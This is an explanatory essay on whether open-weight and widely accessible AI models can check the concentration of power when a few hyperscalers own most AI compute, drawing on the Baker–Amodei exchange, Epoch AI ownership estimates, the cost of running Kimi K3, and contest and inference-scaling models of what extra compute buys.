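# Does wide access to AI models prevent the concentration of power when a few owners hold the computers?

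## What does the question mean, and who owns the computers that run AI?

AI could concentrate power if one company, one government or a small group of either used capable systems to dominate everyone else in markets, in politics or by force. Some propose wide access as a safeguard, arguing that if almost anyone can use a capable model, no company or state will face a public without one. Sceptics reply that a model does little for people who lack the computers to run it at scale, and that a few very large firms own most of those computers. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly debated these views in August 2026.

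On the *All-In* podcast, Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic flatly denied this rumour, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026), but Baker's broader argument does not depend on it. He made that argument in a reply on X to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, which the Chinese news site ifeng published in full in translation in *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). Baker accepts that AI may be dangerous and sees two ways to respond: regulation can concentrate it in the hands of a few chosen companies and politicians, or society can spread it widely. He grants that both sides have reasonable arguments but favours spreading it, partly because hoping for a benevolent absolute power has a poor historical record, a point he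 takes from Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He also wants as many AI systems as possible to exist, so that at least one is likely to share his values, and he expects them to hold one another in check, much as people do.

Amodei called this "a false choice". He wrote that rules can burden the largest developers while sparing small ones, and gave the example of California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also argued that impartial institutions themselves spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He thinks AI is "structurally" a technology that concentrates power because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers put more resources into them. In his view, open models, which anyone can download, would "help some" but are "nowhere near a sufficient solution", because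 they shift power towards "those with the most compute and chips".

Amodei has an interest in that conclusion. His company sells access to closed models and has yet to release an open one, as TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* notes. It did not sign an industry letter supporting open models that Willison (2026) discussed in early August. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who co-hosts *All-In*, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture by seeking rules so heavy that only Anthropic could easily comply. Amodei opposes a ban on open models and agrees that they can widen access, competition and customers' control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The other camp has interests too, though neither side's interests make its argument wrong. Baker was an early investor in SpaceX, which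 owns an AI developer. Zuckerberg's Meta is among the five largest American owners of AI chips, so a world of free models and scarce chips would suit it.

The two men were also partly answering different questions, so both claims could be true. Baker argued that spreading AI is safer than handing it to a chosen few. Amodei argued that spreading open models will not be enough on its own to keep power dispersed.

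### Models, weights and access

"Distribute" can mean several things. To train a model, a developer runs a very large amount of data through a network and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, which costs money every time somebody uses it. Training and inference both need compute, which means the chips and data centres as well as the amount of calculation they supply.

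An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download, usually without the training data or the code. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back. With API access, the provider keeps the weights, and users send requests over the internet to computers that the provider or a cloud company operates, on terms that the provider sets and can change. In a common intermediate case, users run an open-weight model on the computers of a large cloud company, which hosts such models alongside closed ones.

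Zuckerberg wants advanced AI "broadly distributed" to billions of people, and he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worries him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that under this plan billions of people would be running one company's agents on that company's infrastructure: "Giving everyone a terminal connected to the king's computer does not distribute the kingdom." The objection is strong against hosted access but weaker against downloadable weights, which nobody can switch off remotely. For those, sceptics have to point to the cost of running them instead.

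### What kind of power?

Absolute power is what an actor can do at all, while relative power is what it can do against a rival who is also improving. Suppose a tenants' association can do one unit of legal work a week and its landlord can do 100. Cheap AI raises the association's capacity to 10 units and the landlord's to 2,000, because the landlord can pay for far more inference. The association can do ten times as much as before, but its capacity has fallen from a hundredth of the landlord's to a two-hundredth. Whether this relative loss matters depends on the task. If one competent defence is enough to stop an eviction, the landlord's extra capacity may make very little difference.

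Power can also be economic, political or coercive. Economic power is control over income, prices and jobs. Political power is influence over what a state decides. Coercive power is the ability to force people, by violence, by detention or by wrecking the systems they rely on. A firm can have great economic power without having a police force. But one kind of power can turn into another, and Amodei describes this danger in an essay passage that Douglas posted in Anthropic's defence. In 瓦砾村夫's summary, once wealth is concentrated enough, a few people steer policy while ordinary citizens lose the economic leverage that made governments listen to them. So a safeguard could work well against a monopolist but not against an army, or protect small businesses for ten years while their owners lose political influence.

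### The claim and the reply

Stated as an argument, the case for wide access has three premises:

1. Access gives capability. A person or small group with a capable model can do work that used to take hired experts or a large staff.
2. Capability gives power. Whoever can do more can earn more, bargain harder and resist better.
3. Many small powers check a large one. If millions of people each gain some power, no single company or state can dominate them all.

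Premise 1 looks the safest, provided that access lasts and the model people can get is not too far behind the best one. Premise 2 is plainly true of absolute power, but the conclusion is about domination, which depends on relative power, and the argument assumes the premise holds there too without showing it. Premise 3 is the boldest, because it requires the small powers to push in roughly the same direction, or at least to be so hard to subdue one by one that nobody tries. Baker's hope that some AI will share his values does not support this premise, because an AI could share his values and still be weak. His expectation that many systems will balance one another is relevant, but balances among people have depended on no individual being vastly stronger than the rest, and whether AI preserves that condition is in dispute.

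The reply is that capability requires more than a model. Economists call two goods complements when each is worth more alongside the other, as with printers and ink. If somebody gives printers away, the money moves to whoever sells the ink. A model's complements include compute, private data, existing customers and the channels that reach them, such as an operating system or a search page. If a few firms hold these, free models raise everybody's capability but raise theirs the most. Xataka's *La IA tiende a concentrar el poder* reports that Douglas made this point about compute in the August exchange, arguing that even fully open models do not solve inequality while a few well-funded laboratories hold the computers. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computers became smaller and more dispersed, with the present, when AI systems are growing and sit in ever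 larger data centres.

Defenders of this reply have to show that the complements are scarce, that owning more of them brings dominance and not merely size, and that their owners will use them to shut others out. Chip owners, like landlords, have limited power over their customers when they have many competitors. If they compete hard to rent to anyone, a small user may get what it needs at a fair price without owning chips. At least there are figures for the number of chip owners.

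### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates that five American hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data-centre fleets) held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the fourth quarter of 2025. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. To add up different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

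Google owns the most AI computing power by a wide margin. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates its holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs account for almost 4 million of these. Chinese companies together hold just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, though that figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

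Five is more than one, and these five are rivals. On these numbers nobody is close to owning the world's compute outright. For coercive and political power the picture is less comforting, because all five are American companies and one government can therefore write rules for some 70% of the total. (Where the machines physically stand is another matter, which Epoch's ownership data do not cover.)

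Epoch AI (2026) has to estimate who owns the chips because it cannot see anybody's inventory. It works out total chip sales from manufacturers' earnings reports, analysts' estimates and press coverage, then divides the chips among owners. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's disclosure that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. It uses analysts' figures to split that half among the hyperscalers and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment. It then runs simulations over the uncertain quantities and reports the median.

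Revisions to the estimates give a rough sense of their margin of error. In an earlier newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that the five companies owned about two-thirds of the compute, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. The estimated share has moved by several points between versions, but the estimated rise, seven or eight points in less than two years, has hardly changed. It seems safe to say that the five companies own most of the compute, but not to state their share to the nearest percentage point.

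The gaps in the estimates matter more for this question, and Epoch AI discloses most of them. A sizeable minority of chips falls under "Other", which combines smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses with their own machines and public research laboratories. Some data centres that Epoch assigns to one company have co-owners. Chips enter the count when the manufacturer records the sale, which can be weeks or months before anyone switches them on. The estimates cover only data-centre chips, so they leave out the laptops and home graphics cards that people use to run small open-weight models. That omission makes ownership look somewhat more concentrated than it is for light uses, but probably makes little difference for heavy ones.

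The series also stops at the end of 2025. Epoch left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final. The hyperscalers' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the shares may have changed after 2025.

### Owning, renting and using

Companies can rent compute instead of owning it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

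| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
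| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI itself |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's compute, the world has about 20 million, and the five developers were using about 30% of it, including about 15% used by OpenAI and Anthropic together. This is rough arithmetic across two datasets, but it contradicts Amodei's claim that those with the most compute are "roughly the frontier labs plus maybe hardware providers". At the end of 2025, the hyperscalers had the most. They rented some of it to AI developers, including Amodei's own company, Anthropic, but much of it went to other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and AI features in their own products.

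An AI developer that rents its computers can lose them at short notice. Signal/Noise's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*, a newsletter that cites SpaceX's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs to May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX's own AI arm competes with Anthropic's models. If one of the richest AI developers in the world rents part of its computing power on those terms, a small firm with an open-weight model and a cloud account should not assume that its own terms are better.

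Amodei's description may still come true. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic are the final users of about a third of the compute coming online this year, often in buildings that others own. He expects their share to grow because they can outbid almost anybody for more. A megawatt of computing capacity costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, he says, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. The forecast for 2028 is one analyst's, and it assumes that such margins survive competition. Epoch AI is more cautious but also thinks that the top developers may take a much larger share within a few years. In that case, a small user who needs chips to run an open-weight model would be bidding against the companies whose power the model was supposed to check.

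## What does releasing a model hand over, and what stays with its maker?

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). It ranked fourth in the world that month on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, according to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Anyone can download K3. Nageswaran wrote in *Open weight AI has already diffused across the world* that anyone can also change it and run it on their own computer, but few people own a computer that could run it. The download also leaves out most of what Moonshot would need to build a successor.

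### What the download contains

Releasing a model's weights gives others a complete copy of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, examine its internals and train it further on their own material (fine-tuning), though the licence may set limits. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that open weights do not always come with an unrestricted right to modify or redistribute the model.

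The training data and training code normally stay with the maker. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), most leading Chinese developers publish the weights and the architecture (the layout of the network) but keep the data, the software that prepares it and the training code. Such models therefore fail the Open Source Initiative's strict definition of open-source AI, which, according to Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, requires public data and a public training method. Without these, an outsider cannot rebuild the model or see what shaped it. For example, Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Outsiders can measure this flaw, but they cannot look for its cause in the training data.

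Releasing a model does not hand over the feedback its maker gets from users. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that customers of a closed model give away knowledge about their business through their prompts and corrections, on top of the money they pay. A company that runs K3 on its own machines keeps that knowledge, but it receives nothing of what Moonshot learns from its own users. Companies with private copies also do not pool what they learn, so the developer with the most popular hosted service still sees the most feedback. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) lists user feedback among the reasons developers give for spreading their tools widely.

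A release also gives other companies the right to host the model, but not the servers to run it on. Any company with servers can sell access to K3, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI. The Manhattan Institute argues that competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Customers who dislike one host can use the same model through another.

Distribution also stays with the maker. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, found that American companies bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made, up from 53% a year earlier. Most evidently want a finished product, and weights are far from that. But established sellers do not always win these customers. Start-ups took 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, although their established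 rivals had customer lists and data. Cursor, a coding tool, took a significant share from Microsoft's GitHub Copilot partly because it offered users new frontier models immediately, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. This is good evidence that access to a strong model can help a newcomer, but Cursor used a closed model through an API and did not need the weights.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

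A release does not include the computers needed to run the model, and the largest models need many chips. To save memory, engineers often compress each parameter to 4 bits, or half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 17.5 of them. The chips also need memory for the text that each user has in progress, and they usually come in servers of eight, so three servers, with 24 chips and 1,920 gigabytes, would be a sensible minimum.

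Suppose an H100 costs $30,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. These are round numbers, and real prices change a lot. Then 24 chips cost $720,000, before networking, electricity, cooling and staff. Renting them costs $72 an hour, or about $630,000 for a year of continuous use. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be needed, but each costs more.

| Model | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Hardware that would hold them |
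|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (27 billion parameters) | 13.5 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| A model of 120 billion parameters | 60 GB | One high-end laptop with 128 GB |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 1,400 GB | 24 H100s, in three servers |

Individuals can run the smallest of these models on their own computers. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, runs Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop, and the Atlantic Council expected more than 30 laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory to go on sale in the autumn. K3 would fill the memory of eleven laptops with 128 gigabytes each. Chinese developers often use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only a small part of the network at a time. This reduces the calculation but not the memory needed, because the next word may require a different part. Someone with too little memory can keep most of the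 weights on a disk, but each answer then takes a long time.

Nageswaran's claim therefore holds for small models but not for K3. A university or a medium-sized company could afford $72 an hour, but a household could not. The household can still use K3 cheaply through a host, which shares its chips among many customers and charges by the request. But it then depends on the host, and independence was the main advantage of having the weights. For most people, the strongest open models are therefore hosted services, though more than one company could host them. Running the strongest models independently may become even harder. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and at the upper end the compressed weights would need 63 H100s.

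### Is openness enough to spread power?

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature*, Widder, Whittaker and West argue that full openness is necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient. They define openness by the transparency (others can inspect the system), reusability (others can use it) and extensibility (others can build on it) that it can offer. Few systems that companies call "open" offer all three in full. Even those that do, they argue, do not lower the cost of building a large model from scratch or of running one for many users. Non-commercial projects that publish everything still usually lease their computers from large technology companies. They add that exempting open models from regulation could strengthen the largest firms, several of which were lobbying for such an exemption.

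The K3 arithmetic suggests that their point about compute still holds, but their claim that open AI poses no significant challenge to concentration in the technology industry now looks too strong. In 2023 they could write that only a few large technology companies were able to create and deploy large models from start to finish. Since then, three Chinese developers much smaller than Google (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot) have trained models close to the frontier and given the weights away. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competitors whose models customers can host and adapt themselves. This competition weakens the companies that make closed models but has little effect on those that own data centres.

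"Democratising AI" is a slogan that blurs this distinction, and Seger and colleagues separate four things that people mean by it:

- Use: more people can use AI systems.
- Development: more people can help to design and build them.
- Profits: the money that AI earns reaches more people.
- Governance: more people have a say in how AI is used, developed and shared.

K3's release widened use of the model, at least through cheap hosts. It partly widened development, because others can fine-tune the model but cannot repeat its training. It did not directly share Moonshot's profits, although customers who pay less keep some money that would have gone to a closed provider. Seger and colleagues propose sharing profits through taxation, philanthropy or a "windfall clause", under which AI firms would commit in advance to donate a meaningful part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1% of the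 world's economic output.

The release also didn't give anyone outside Moonshot a say over K3. Moonshot decided to publish it, just as Anthropic decides not to publish its own models. Seger and colleagues point out that shared governance can conflict with wide use, because the public might vote to restrict a dangerous system. Their example is a drug-discovery tool that could also find new toxins. A few licensed researchers could run it, and everyone could have the medicines it helped discover.

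The BLOOM project widened development much further than a release of weights does. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, coordinated more than 1,000 volunteers, who spent about a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The French government funded the project. Volunteers can evidently build a large model together if somebody pays for the computers and the coordination.

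### The case for releasing weights

Open weights can protect people who have no other protection, even if they fall short of redistributing power. Privacy is the clearest example. In January 2026 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. The Atlantic Council points out that OpenAI could comply because the conversations were stored on its servers. If users run a model on their own machines, no provider has a record to hand over.

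For dissidents, that difference can matter more than a model's quality. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026) draws on two years of work with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI. These activists have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. Gladstein argues that closed services put such people at risk, since governments can demand users' data and spies can steal it. These services also usually require a card from a bank the provider trusts, which shuts out billions of people. He writes that nobody can stop a person from downloading an open-weight model.

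The last claim is too strong, because a state that filters the internet can block the download site. A local model also doesn't protect a laptop that already has spyware on it. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. Still, a model of 27 billion parameters on a laptop can translate, summarise and draft without sending the text to anyone else, which is useful to an activist even if the secret police can spend more.

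Open weights also allow research that a closed provider could forbid or quietly hinder. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could degrade a product's answers, without notice, when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, objects less to the policy than to the assumption that the decision was Anthropic's to make. He fears a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do leading work only by joining one of a few private companies.

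However, he wants much more than published weights. He proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute, strong models, talented staff, and public and philanthropic money. He admits that even then its budget would be smaller than those of the largest private laboratories.

### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

K3's debut also started a political fight. Axios reported that the Trump administration had considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories it accused of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Twenty-five companies and organisations released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on 24 July. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the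 five hyperscalers, signed it.

The signatories claim that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers control over their data and tools. They also ask policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared datasets and tools. Releasing weights does not provide these resources, so on this point the signatories agree with Widder and colleagues. The signatories do not promise to release anything themselves, and OpenAI and Google signed while keeping their best models closed.

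In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei qualified only one of those three claims, writing that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Running K3 takes about 24 chips.

His disagreement with the letter was about safety. He denied that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help somebody weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to put in place. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, as well as a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and tighter controls on chips for China.

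Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* objects that these measures favour whoever already owns the compute. That is plainly true of the chip controls, which are meant to keep a rival short of compute. It is less clear for testing, because Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. But a group that wanted to publish a model as strong as K3 would still have to pass the tests.

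### Who will release the next one?

People can keep using weights they have already downloaded, but those weights become outdated. To keep up, they need someone to train a new model and give it away, and Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. The supply of strong open models therefore depends on a few well-funded firms, any of which can decide to stop releasing them.

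Companies' use of open models can fall when a maker slows its releases. Meta's Llama models were the most popular open-weight choice among American companies, but they had no major update after April 2025. Over the year, open models' share of companies' use fell from 19% to 11%, according to Aigazine, a trade site summarising Menlo's figures. Meta returned in 2026 with Muse Glimmer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives it as an example of an open model small enough for a personal device. The Manhattan Institute complains that American open releases are voluntary and one-off, so developers cannot plan around them.

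Most of the capable open models now come from China, where the state may restrict them. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published draft export controls that would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including the weights. The controls would cover any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure. K3 exceeds the parameter threshold but would be exempt because its technology is already public. A successor of the same size would need a licence.

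CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's attitude, though it may turn out milder than that. The ministries also propose automatic licences for open-source exports, and Colville says in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it is still unclear whether these would amount to more than extra paperwork. ChinaTalk notes that a developer could also stay under the parameter limit by designing a smaller model. The public consultation was due to run until 15 November.

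Even governments depend on these releases. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose their approach, 19 build on another developer's open weights, 17 start from scratch and four do both. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's flagship model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, turned out to build on DeepSeek V3. Both countries can keep the models they have, but to get a better base model they must wait for another release, switch to another supplier or pay to train one themselves.

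### What people actually use

Tully and colleagues estimate in the Menlo report that three companies accounted for 88% of business use of language models through APIs in 2025, a figure that has been widely repeated. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. They surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies, asked how each company divided its work among models, weighted the answers by the scale of each business and checked the result against published finances. The shares approximate money spent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so the ranking calls for some caution, and the combined total for less.

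Usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, suggests the opposite. Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled close to 60% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on the service. That share had almost tripled since January 2026, Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

Both figures could be right. If open models handled 60% of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would take only 13% of the money. The two samples also differ, since OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, while large companies seldom do. Only 11% of the teams in Menlo's mid-2025 survey had changed provider in the past year, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. Download counts would not measure use, because a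 host can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

The Menlo survey is also seven months older than K3, and the market has probably changed since. In September, DSHR's Blog (2026) cited a press analysis finding that American closed models were losing business customers to cheaper Chinese open ones. But the spread of power also depends on whose computers run those models. OpenRouter's users send their requests to other people's computers, so its 60% measures how much business open models have taken from closed ones, not how many people have stopped depending on a host.

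## Which kinds of power need only the model, and which need many computers?

Depending on a host costs a user more in some tasks than in others. Someone who wants to know whether a contract contains a trap needs one good answer, and several competing hosts can supply it. A company that searches for new drugs can use as much inference as it can pay for, and a trading firm needs more than its rivals have. Free weights could therefore spread one kind of power and leave another where it was. Tasks fall roughly into four groups:

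- Single-copy tasks: one competent copy of the model is enough. Ordinary legal or medical advice belongs here, and so do checking a contract and repairing one's own code.
- Volume tasks: output grows with the number of copies at work. Examples are research, mass analysis of data and large software projects.
- Contests: the result depends on outspending a rival. Markets, the struggle for public attention and armed conflict look like this.
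- Gated tasks: the scarce input is neither the model nor compute. It may be customers, private data, legal authority or physical force.

The grouping of these examples is a guess. Good experiments exist for two of them, mathematical research and political persuasion, and persuasion fits its group badly.

### Copies, output and contests

The number of copies that an owner can run is its compute, C, divided by the compute that one copy needs, c:

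copies = C / c

A copy here means one installation of the model working at full capacity, which may be answering many short requests at once. A simple formula for the joint output of all the copies is:

output = copies^b

The exponent b describes how much extra copies help. If b is 1, twice as many copies do twice as much work, as when each one reads a different pile of documents. If b is 0.5, an owner needs four times as many copies to double its output. If b is 0, extra copies add nothing, as when the first copy has already answered the owner's question.

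In a contest, success also depends on what the rival does. Economists often use a contest function for this, which gives the chance that owner 1 beats owner 2:

chance = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

Here m measures how strongly compute affects the result. At m = 0, each side has an equal chance of winning, however much compute either uses. At m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined compute.

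Suppose two owners have identical weights for a model that fills a server of eight H100s. One has 8 chips and can run one copy, while the other has 5 million, about what Google owned at the end of 2025, and can run up to 625,000 copies. No owner gives all its chips to one task, so the table also shows a rival that uses 5,000 chips, a thousandth of that fleet. In each row, b and m have the same value, which assumes that a side's chance of winning is proportional to its output.

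| Value of b and m | Output of 5 million chips, compared with 8 | Small owner's chance of winning | Output of 5,000 chips, compared with 8 | Small owner's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 50% | the same | 50% |
| 0.5 | 791 times | 0.13% | 25 times | 3.8% |
| 1 | 625,000 times | 0.00016% | 625 times | 0.16% |

Giving away the weights makes the two owners equal in the top row. It barely changes their relative power in the bottom row, although the small owner can now do things it couldn't do before. People who disagree about wide access mostly disagree about which row the important tasks belong in.

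The compute per copy, c, cancels out of these ratios as long as both owners can run at least one copy. If the model needs 24 chips, as Kimi K3 does, an owner of eight cannot run it, however low b is. Tasks that need only one copy therefore still require a minimum number of chips, even if having more brings no further advantage.

In some contests m may be above 1, for example in markets where the fastest trader takes nearly all the profit. A trading firm with twice the compute of its rival wins two times in three at m = 1 and four times in five at m = 2. But these values of m are assumed rather than measured. The function also treats the two sides alike, while in cyber security the attacker and the defender have different jobs, and one may be much easier than the other.

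### What more spending buys in mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to measure the value of extra inference, because software can check the answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty. He included only problems for which a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

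Each model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The models worked without human help or internet access. They had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

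Epoch then gave the same version of Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and changed the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch cautions in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the five solutions are not a benchmark score, because the budgets and the number of attempts varied from problem to problem.

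Still, the two totals allow a rough estimate of b. Spending rose elevenfold and solutions rose from two to five, which fits a b of about 0.4. But the $20,000 figure is too low, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and Epoch's meter used those of an older, cheaper model. Each failed attempt actually cost $545 to $572, so the run cost closer to $37,000. Astra also solved a third problem in that run, for $405, which Adamczewski and Bloom left out of the score because it exceeded the $300 limit. If that solution is counted, the increase is from three solutions for $37,000 to five for $220,000, which gives a b of about 0.3.

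Estimates from five solved problems are unreliable, and a pattern seen over an elevenfold increase in spending is weak evidence about a 625,000-fold one. If the pattern did hold that far, the owner of 5 million chips would solve between 50 and 200 times as many problems as the owner of eight. That lead is enormous, but thousands of times smaller than the lead in chips.

The results for individual problems are more encouraging for small users, because they show that some research problems are single-copy tasks. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271, and problem 126 in all four, for between $154 and $249. Anyone who could pay a few hundred dollars would probably have got those results, and a company with a million times as much money would have gained nothing by spending it.

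Two others, problems 548 and 571, were each solved in one of three attempts. Three attempts are too few to establish the chance of success, but if it is one in three, a user who can afford one attempt will probably fail, while a user who can afford ten has a 98% chance of at least one proof. The large owner also doesn't need to know beforehand which problems are soluble, because it can try all 68 and accept the failures, as Epoch did.

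Spending more did not always help. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, between two and five on each, and solved none of them. AI later did better on the benchmark. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page tracking it, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. A stronger model, a larger budget or both could explain the improvement.

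The four models that scored zero had the same nominal budget as Astra, $300 per problem. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, similarly says that new models often achieve results that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any price. An owner with old weights may therefore be unable to match a newer model by spending more, so the delay before open models catch up matters as much as the number of chips.

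### Longer thinking means fewer copies

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they answer better when they can write more. Developers call it inference scaling when they deliberately use more computing per answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Oxford researcher Toby Ord tried to estimate how much of these models' progress came from it. He compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early reasoning model, with the older model he assumes it was developed from.

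Ord separated the gain when both models wrote answers of the same length from the further gain when the newer model reasoned for longer. On a set of difficult competition problems, longer reasoning accounted for 28 of the 34 percentage points gained, at up to 30 times the cost per answer. Across three mathematics and science tests, it accounted for 63% to 92% of the gain. The two models date from 2024 and 2025, and Ord did not have data to repeat the analysis for later generations.

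Inference scaling raises c, the compute each copy needs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a case where every task takes 100 times as much inference. The same chips can then run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. The owner of 5 million chips would go from 625,000 copies to 6,250, which is still a large workforce. The owner of eight chips would go from one copy to a hundredth of a copy, so a job that used to take an hour would take about four days.

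Two of Ord's conclusions support the sceptics of wide access. If performance depends on heavy inference, open weights become somewhat less valuable to their users, who must still pay for the inference, which is the main cost. Users with more money also get better answers from the same model, which was less true when everybody paid for a similar service. Ord noted that OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the versions that used the most inference.

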